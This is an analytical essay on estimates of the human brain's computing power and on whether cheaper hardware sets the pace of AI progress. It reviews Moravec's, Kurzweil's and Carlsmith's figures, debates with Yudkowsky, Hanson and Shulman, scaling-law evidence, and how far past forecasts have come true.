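These estimates depend heavily on the assumed signalling rate. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, far less often than Kurzweil or Bostrom assumed. At that rate, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, which eliminates the gap between his estimate and Moravec's.

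This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because counting signals may be the wrong way to measure computation. Moravec made his first estimate in the 1970s by counting switching operations, but by 1998 he had rejected that approach. He told Sandberg, "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

Carlsmith shows how wrong an estimate based on counting parts can be by applying the method to a V100, a chip whose speed is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The true figure is about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. An estimate based on counting synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if a neuron does more with each signal than the researcher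 assumed.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He tried four methods of estimating what computing speed would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can.

Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms. The table's last row covers the effect of each signal on the cell that receives it, but a model must also calculate when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires. A very simple rule takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard and fairly detailed description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, take about a million. The total for firing is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that learning would fit within the same range. He doubted that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells and the activity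 of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), would add much, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signals between neurons.

Some evidence suggests that the true figure is well above this range. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, imitating the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the figure may also be below the range, because the activity of thousands of neurons can often be described with only about ten variables, which suggests that a model could treat them together instead of one by one.

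The second method, which Moravec also used, estimates the computation needed for one brain function and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applied it to the retina and to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. In his middle case for the visual cortex, he supposed that recognising objects takes 1% of the region's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. He also supposed that a program that recognises objects as well as a person does would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, or about 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing that figure by the share of the brain's capacity gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases give 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

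Carlsmith admits that he largely made up these inputs. It is also unclear whether the percentage means anything, and he compares estimating it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Kurzweil once used a similar method with software that locates sounds and got 10¹⁴, a 200th of his earlier estimate from counting connections.

The third method uses physics to estimate an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit). The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit per operation, so on the brain's power it could not exceed 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit on what a computer would need to match the brain, because some computations can in principle avoid erasing bits, but several experts told Carlsmith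 that the real requirement was probably far lower.

The fourth method compares how fast information moves within a brain and a computer. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but doesn't vouch for either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the brain's communication capacity was no greater than a V100 GPU's, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts measured the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers, applied it to the brain, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

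Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are one person's judgements, and Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. Some experts assumed that a simple model of a neuron would be enough until someone showed otherwise, while others assumed that every biological detail might matter until someone showed that it didn't.

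Neuroscientists had not settled which default was better. Researchers had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor and found patterns in the data, but could not work out how the chip processed information.

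The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, the computation that a fixed budget buys would reach the top of the range about 23 years after it reached the bottom.

### Simulating, matching and producing a brain

Estimates also differ because researchers are measuring different things. Some estimate the speed needed to simulate the brain's parts, which has almost no upper limit because a simulation can always include more detail. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave figures ranging from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons in groups to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith reports that participants in a 2007 workshop on copying brains into computers thought the necessary level of detail would probably require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

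Matching the brain's performance can take much less computation than simulating its neurons. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a huge number of neural signals, while a computer gets the same answer with one operation. Moravec's and Carlsmith's estimates are for matching performance, so a program can omit any detail of the brain that doesn't affect it.

The third quantity is the total number of operations needed to produce a capable system, which is comparable to training compute. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. That total might be a rough measure of the computation a person needs to learn, but it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that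 produced the structure a baby's brain already has.

Including the computation involved in evolution makes the total far larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) describes an internet estimate from about 2006 that added up the computation in all the brains that lived before modern humans and came to more than 10⁴⁰ operations. Forecasting when somebody could create human-level AI requires a figure of this third kind, so Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work as an input to estimates of the computation needed for training.

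### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks that estimates of the brain's computation are useless for predicting when AI will arrive. In a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, he notes that the brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Moravec's prediction has the same form, since he estimates how much computation the brain uses and expects similar intelligence from a machine that has as much. Yudkowsky argues that if this reasoning were valid for computation, it would be valid for energy too.

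The energy version sounds silly because people know how differently cells and transistors use energy. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, and less still about how a future AI would. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how either uses computation is no reason to expect them to need the same amount.

This is a strong objection to the claim that AI will arrive when computers reach the brain's speed, but a weaker one to the claim that some such speed would be enough. Matching the brain's power use of twenty watts wouldn't guarantee anything about what a machine can do. But a computer that could reproduce all the brain's relevant signals in real time could do the brain's mental work with the right program.

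Carlsmith defends only this second claim, and explains it with an analogy to bridges. If the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, a builder knows that 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge. A more efficient design might need far fewer, but the builder can't tell how many from the existing bridge.

Yudkowsky is confident that a better design than the brain's exists. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises something at a glance, and it compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform about a billion steps in a row each second. A machine that does 1,000 steps one after another can always imitate one that does 1,000 steps at once, but the parallel machine often can't imitate the serial one, because many tasks need the result of one step before the next can begin. The brain may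 therefore use a great many operations on tasks that a fast serial machine could do with few.

Yudkowsky also argues that neurons are imprecise, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than it would take transistors. Evolution has been refining neurons for far longer than it has been refining general intelligence, yet brains still use about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for their computation. He infers that the brain's "software" is unlikely to be even 1% efficient.

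Energy use is weak evidence about how efficient software is, because a machine can waste power while running an excellent program. Still, the arguments together make it likely that the brain uses more computation than the minimum needed for its tasks, though they don't show how much more. Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that had to match people at every task might need almost as much computation as the brain.

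### Evolution as a blind designer

Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that evolution produced general intelligence with about this much computation, even though it has no foresight. Human engineers can plan, he argues, so they should be able to do the same with at most ten or a hundred times as much. An extra factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which would push the forecast date back by about 11 years at the recent pace.

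The real Moravec had made a similar argument. In his replies to commenters, he estimated that evolution reached human intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", meaning individual lives that succeeded or failed. He thought engineers would need far fewer, because they had already made much of the same progress and could study biological solutions when they got stuck.

Yudkowsky answers that, if this theory were right, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and eyesight of spiders, which have tiny brains, but they had not. The theory also leaves out how much searching evolution did. A blind process that makes 10¹⁸ attempts can find designs that an intelligent engineer with a few thousand attempts would miss. Evolution's lack of foresight therefore makes a small engineering overhead plausible, but it doesn't justify a limit of a hundredfold.

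One of Yudkowsky's characters offers a looser version of Moravec's argument, without an exact date. The character suggests that human-level AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform only 10⁷ operations a second, and that it would be surprising if it still didn't exist once they perform 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky replies that a range of 12 powers of ten, or about 40 doublings, is so wide that it could contain the right answer by coincidence.

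The brain estimate is most useful as a soft upper bound on the speed a finished system needs. The system could need more speed than this because the estimate may be too low, and because engineers may keep using methods worse than the brain's for a long time. The bound also doesn't cover how much memory the system needs.

Moravec's 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure from the lower half of Carlsmith's range, but it isn't enough by itself to forecast a date. The Fugaku supercomputer had passed the top of that range by 2020. Unless the brain needs well over 10¹⁷, enough speed is already available to buy, so better brain estimates would mainly help forecasters judge when it becomes cheap.

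## Arguments that hardware sets the pace of AI progress

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, so the argument from computing prices depends on its third premise, that capable machines appear soon after hardware powerful enough to run them becomes affordable. Moravec defended that premise for more than twenty years.

### Moravec's thesis

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI researchers were failing because the PDP-10, a standard machine in their laboratories, had about a millionth of the power of a human nervous system. He thought they were spending their time looking for methods that needed little computing power, and that such methods might not exist. He compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines found it very hard. With enough power even "a shingle will fly",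 and engineers could then study lift and turbulence on aircraft that already flew. Moravec also doubted that intelligence was very hard to build, because it had evolved separately in mammals, birds and octopuses.

The essay also argues that more computing power would partly replace clever methods and help people find them. Researchers could run competing schemes that had been too slow to try, and use the results to improve them. Faster machines would also take over some of the programming and mathematics.

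John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even on machines a billion times as powerful, and he thought existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Moravec's figures implied that a PDP-10 could do all the visual system's work on one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. McCarthy argued that if speed were all that was missing, somebody should already have been able to demonstrate machine vision, only very slowly.

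This is a good objection to the claim that computing power is enough. It is a weaker objection to the claim that computing power helps people find methods, since nobody can refine a program quickly when each test takes two days. McCarthy himself granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

By 1998 Moravec had more evidence. Vision programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a complex grey patch with 10, and follow a road with 100. Programs that read printed text began to work well when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once machines passed 100 MIPS.

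He also had an explanation for the slow decades before that. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs still ran on about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so each group bought cheaper machines, eventually workstations that cost about $10,000. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

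Chess served as a rough comparison group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, so the freeze in computing power did not affect chess. Chess programs improved steadily from a beginner's rating in 1956 to the world champion's level in 1997.

The comparison is suggestive, but chess also has fixed rules and an exact score, which make progress easier whatever the hardware. The methods also changed along with the machines in the 1990s, as programs that learned from examples replaced handwritten rules. Moravec could fairly say that learning needed the extra MIPS, but someone could also use the same history to credit the new methods.

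Włodzisław Duch, who commented on the 1998 paper, offered Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had emphasised how many logical inferences its computers would perform each second, and "not much came out of it". Moravec answered that AI researchers still underestimated scale. He noted that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, and estimated that the computers fell short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

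### Sutton and Shulman on computation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human expertise "by a large margin". He attributed this ultimately to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods overtake those built on human knowledge. In chess, according to Sutton, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov.

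If Sutton is right, cheaper hardware largely determines which methods succeed. But somebody must still invent the general method, and Sutton's lesson can't be used to estimate how much computation a new ability will take, so it helps a forecaster predict the direction of progress but not its timing.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued for forecasting from hardware in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Progress in AI depends on computation, human research and time. Computation has grown by many powers of ten, while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few. Shulman concluded that computation should have "pride of place" in a forecast because it is the biggest source of change. He also argued that computation accounts for some of the gains that people attribute to software, because cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments and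 makes it worthwhile to use algorithms that need a lot of computation.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, pointed out that a constant number of researchers still adds to knowledge every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow progress in algorithms. She asked whether any amount of hardware would let chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered from simple scripts, compete with the language model GPT-3.

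Shulman pointed to experiments that ran old chess programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. He added that new algorithms work poorly on old machines, which suggests that much software work consists of adapting programs to new hardware. Charlie Steiner replied that the modern program Stockfish beats older programs on equal hardware, as long as the computer has enough memory to load it.

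Mark Xu combined these observations by suggesting that each algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps a lot, and that returns fall off steeply beyond it. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they extend this range.

Later experiments support part of this argument. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Most of the other improvements tested gave about the same gain at every size, and their combined gain was less than tenfold. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so the results for large models are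 extrapolations.

Shulman is right that much of the transformer's value appeared only because developers had more computing to use, but the same computing would also have achieved much less without the transformer. When two inputs multiply each other's effect, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

Some progress comes from better training text and has little to do with chips or model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on every combination of publicly known designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a scale at which a design like the transformer shows only part of its advantage. Still, people had to learn how to select and filter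 text, which a graph of chip prices doesn't show.

### Measurements in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) made the most careful attempt to measure hardware's share of progress across several fields. They collected records of how well computer systems performed and how much computing power they used. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance it explained.

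| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each range | Error falls by about 0.3°F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the time trend |

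In all five fields, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Each doubling added about 73 points to a chess program's rating, enough to score roughly 60% against the same program with half the computing power. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published a chart in which chess ratings rise in an almost straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grows exponentially. This is the pattern one would expect if Moravec's premise were true. It also means that progress slows when computing power takes longer to double.

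The percentages are much weaker evidence than they look. Computing power rose over the same years as the quality of algorithms and, in weather forecasting, the quality of observations, so the effect of computing estimated from a fitted line includes the effects of anything else that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' tests. The US weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see what a computer twice as fast would achieve. Such tests show that more computing improves forecasts, but they don't show that it produced 90% of the improvement since the 1970s.

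According to their chess section, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 processor would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing. Better software alone could therefore have replaced a great deal of hardware, so 88% can't be the contribution of hardware by itself. Computing explains only half of the variation in Go, which had a famous advance in method in 2006, when programs began to judge moves by playing out many random continuations.

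The other fields have little data. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five usable figures for computing power, one of them an estimate. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%, leaving only BP. The 85% figure for BP excludes the part of the record that a simple time trend explains.

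### Scaling laws

Language models provide more regular evidence. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its "loss", which is lower when it predicts unseen text better. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the central finding: loss falls predictably as developers increase the model's size, its training data and its training compute. A simple version of the scaling law is:

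loss = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and a and b are numbers fitted to experiments. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, the reduction would be 11%, and halving the removable loss would take 20 doublings of training compute, or about a millionfold increase.

Such a law helps Moravec's case because developers can predict an improvement before they pay for it. But the law summarizes experiments, and no deeper theory guarantees that it will hold. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the fitted exponents need not be universal and that even the form of the equation may be an artefact of the fitting. The first widely used law, from 2020, led developers to put too much of their extra computing into larger models and too little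 into more data. Researchers corrected it in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues report that the error came partly from fitting the law to small models.

Loss across 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Raschka (2026) stated his conclusion in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and he is clearly right about pretraining at OpenAI. Critics have often predicted that scaling is about to stop working. In the same month that researchers were discussing the OpenAI figures, Stanford University's AI100 study concluded that scaling was hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. However, the OpenAI figures show loss by date, so they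 don't show how much of the acceleration came from more computing and how much from better methods.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This stage also uses computation, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes its returns with a different curve, which is S-shaped and eventually flattens. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), predictions for mathematics stayed reliable up to one doubling beyond the computation used to fit the curve, whereas Moravec's forecast needed about twenty doublings. Predictions for coding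 and planning varied more.

Individual abilities can also depart from the overall trend. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of computation and method, using the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the leading models but only 32% of the differences across the whole sample. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency.

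The high share at the top reflects how fast training compute grew. In the study's data, the best model of early 2025 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best of 2023, which is about 12 doublings. Improvements in method that all developers shared were worth a factor of 7.5, or about three doublings. Cheaper chips can explain very little of the growth in compute, since at the recent pace a fixed budget buys only about twice as much computing after two years. The rest had to come mainly from larger budgets. The study therefore links ability closely to computation, but only loosely to the price of computation, which Moravec extrapolated.

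### Hanson's questions

Hanson had criticized the same weak points in 1998. He first asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that none of them had a fast one during the freeze. Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

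In 1992 Moravec adapted a robot program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer. He also estimated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that if those sites received all the remaining money, each would still have ten times as much as before, so by Moravec's logic progress would still speed up.

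Moravec then conceded that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" in extreme cases, though he still thought computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time. His model of fewer researchers with more computing power each shows the extent of this concession. The last column shows the number of researchers multiplied by the years they have.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years by then |
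|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 unit | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 units | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 units | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 units | 14 | 140 |

For AI to arrive in year 14, each of the ten researchers would have to accomplish about 140 times as much per year as each of the thousand, with 100 times the computing power. The early dates thus require a researcher's output to grow slightly faster than their computing power. Moravec gave luck as one reason to doubt that ten people could manage this, since luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

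Once he said that, year 20 was only the year the hardware would be ready. AI would arrive then only if 20,000 researcher-years were enough, and the model doesn't include the number required. Hanson therefore asked for a production function, which in economics is a formula relating inputs to output. Here the inputs would be researchers and MIPS, and the output would be the rate of successful trials.

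Moravec never provided a production function. Thompson and colleagues do use one, but its output is the performance of a chess program or a weather forecast. They considered modelling the growth of knowledge instead but decided against it, so their estimates don't resolve Hanson's objection either.

Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need fast processors, and had chosen problems where programs were limited by how much knowledge they contained. If those researchers were right, faster machines would do little for their fields. The five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied are open to the same objection, because all of them obviously benefit from heavy calculation.

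In reply, Moravec said that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He thought that most human intelligence was unconscious and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether progress in gathering that knowledge would keep pace with hardware, and Moravec gave no direct answer. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, he conceded that the idea that AI had sufficient hardware but was missing concepts "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

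Language models now provide a better answer than Moravec had at the time. A program can acquire knowledge by processing text, without people entering it by hand, and Mertens and colleagues found that scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rise with training compute. The program still depends on people having written the text, which no trend in chip prices would have predicted.

### Three quantities and one graph

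Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* turns these doubts into a general objection. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computation AI requires at each level of knowledge. It arrives when:

computation available in year t ≥ computation required, given what people know in year t

The left side rises over time and the right side falls, so Yudkowsky agrees that they will eventually meet. But forecasters can graph only the left side. He compares Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. To show why knowing one rate precisely doesn't help, he offers a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's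 minimum.

An example shows how much the missing quantities matter. Suppose today's methods require a million times the computation a given budget buys, and computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. If methods did not improve, the wait would be 34 years. If better methods also halved the requirement every 1.7 years, the wait would be 17 years, and if they halved it twice as fast, about 11. If today's methods instead required a billion times what the budget buys, each wait would be 50% longer.

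The best reply, already in Moravec's 1976 essay, is that cheap computation makes the knowledge easier to find. Kosoy described a strong version, in which researchers always discover good algorithms soon after the hardware to run them appears. Knowledge would then follow computation with a short delay, and forecasters could get most of the information they need from the hardware graph. The long period when machines stayed at 1 MIPS fits this view, since adding research groups achieved little while the hardware was unchanged. The transformer fits too, because its advantage is much larger at scales that earlier researchers couldn't afford.

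The reply makes hardware a better guide to the direction and rough speed of progress than Yudkowsky allows, but it doesn't justify using hardware to forecast a date. Kosoy saw no reason why very different algorithms should all fall on one smooth curve relating computation to performance, and the Fifth Generation project shows that the delay isn't always short. A forecaster would also need to know how much new knowledge each doubling of computation produces, which is part of the production function that Hanson asked for. Researchers can measure how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a task that programs can already do, but they have no starting figure for an ability that no program has yet.

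## What became of Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Several of the dates in Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts had passed by December 2026. Their forecasts of hardware should be scored separately from their forecasts of what AI would be able to do, because either can come true without the other.

### The dates

Moravec made his boldest forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He expected a million dollars to buy the computing power of a human brain within ten years, and machines that think as well as people to begin appearing at the same time if software kept pace. The hardware forecast required computing to become 1,000 times cheaper in a decade. By the doubling times he published later, it became only 30 to 100 times cheaper, so the hardware forecast failed along with the forecast of thinking machines.

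He had postponed both by the time he wrote *Mind Children* (1988). There he estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second, and calculated that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match that before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

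| Year of forecast | Hardware as fast as the brain | Human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1988, for $1 million | 1988 |
| 1988 | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028 |
| 1991 | Before about 2040 | 2030–2040 |
| 1998 | 2020s, for $1,000 | About 2038 |
| 1999 | 2029–2039, in a personal computer | By 2040 |
| 2009 | 2029–2039, in a home computer | Beyond human level "well before 2050" |

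The date for human-level ability slipped by 40 years between the first two forecasts and by only about ten after that.

Grace (2015) seems to have misread Moravec as lengthening his forecast in 2009, when he wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because cost reductions had "abated" since 1990. He had used almost the same sentence in *Rise of the Robots* in 1999, with "30 or 40 years" in place of "20 or 30", so both versions give 2029–2039. In context, he meant that roboticists had stopped using cheaper computers and started using more powerful ones.

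In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his higher estimate for the brain, "around the year 2023". Elsewhere in the essay, he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by around 2020. According to AI Impacts' summary of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. He treated passing the test as the sign of human-level intelligence, and made a bet on his prediction.

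### Whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec who announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky presents this as an early failure of a method that never works. Paul Christiano objected that the relevant section of Moravec's *Mind Children* is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Christiano found no sign that Moravec expected AI as soon as one giant machine matched the brain.

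Christiano is right about the text. The book does mention 2010, but as the date for the $10 million supercomputer. In the opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quotes, Moravec predicts that robots with human intelligence will be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled that the 1988 book had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years, after earlier versions of the argument had relied on supercomputers. He misremembered the price as $10,000 but got the date right. In his 2004 history of his predictions, he added that by the mid-1980s "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely", so he had given up on the one route that could have led to AI in 2010.

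Yudkowsky could still say that Moravec's reasoning implied the earlier date. If computing power determines how fast AI advances, a supercomputer with enough of it should have been able to run a human-level AI. Moravec avoided that conclusion only by assuming that nobody would spend so much to imitate one person.

Yudkowsky's opening example is a prediction that Moravec didn't make, though Yudkowsky's objections to the method don't depend on any particular date. The correction matters for the track record because the date Moravec did give, about 2028, has not yet arrived.

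### The hardware score

Moravec's supercomputer forecast came true early. He reports that several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, though Yudkowsky gives the date as 2008. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second. Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was about two years too early. IBM's Sequoia, in 2012, was the first machine with a peak speed above 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

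The $1,000 forecasts take a little more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second (speed times bits per number). For 16-bit numbers, then:

1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 dollars ÷ 16 bits ≈ 9 × 10¹³ operations a second

This is almost exactly Moravec's 10¹⁴ and nine times his 1988 target for 2030, which the average AI chip passed by early 2023. Google's TPU v6e, the best chip in the data, gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, at what Google pays to have it made.

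The result makes Moravec's forecast look better than it should, for several reasons. It leaves out the server around the chip and assumes the chip always runs at peak speed. Nobody can buy $1,000 worth of a data-centre chip, since an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Moravec also had in mind a home computer that could run any program, whereas AI chips are specialised. He put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS in 2009, a ten-thousandth of his target, and ordinary processors have improved slowly since then.

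Inflation favors Moravec's forecast, because $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025. It also seems fair to count AI chips in a forecast about AI. His hardware forecast therefore looks right to within a small factor for AI calculations, but it hasn't yet been proved right for home computers. Yearly doubling would have met his target in about 2017, so his forecast allowed for somewhat slower progress than that.

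Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 200. At the recent pace, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in about 2039, 16 years later than he predicted. Even if we count 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, his forecast was too high by a factor of 57. That is a generous allowance, made because he might object that he was counting simple calculations of the kind neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

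Kurzweil's high estimate of the brain's computing power matters less than his accelerating growth curve. On that curve, even Moravec's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second would have been available for $1,000 in about 2017.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs to rent

Grace converted Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers. In 2015, renting hardware cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour for each FLOP/s, so hardware matching Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour. She estimated that in about 2009 it had become cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. At the 2015 price, hardware matching Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10¹⁶ cost $1,000 an hour.

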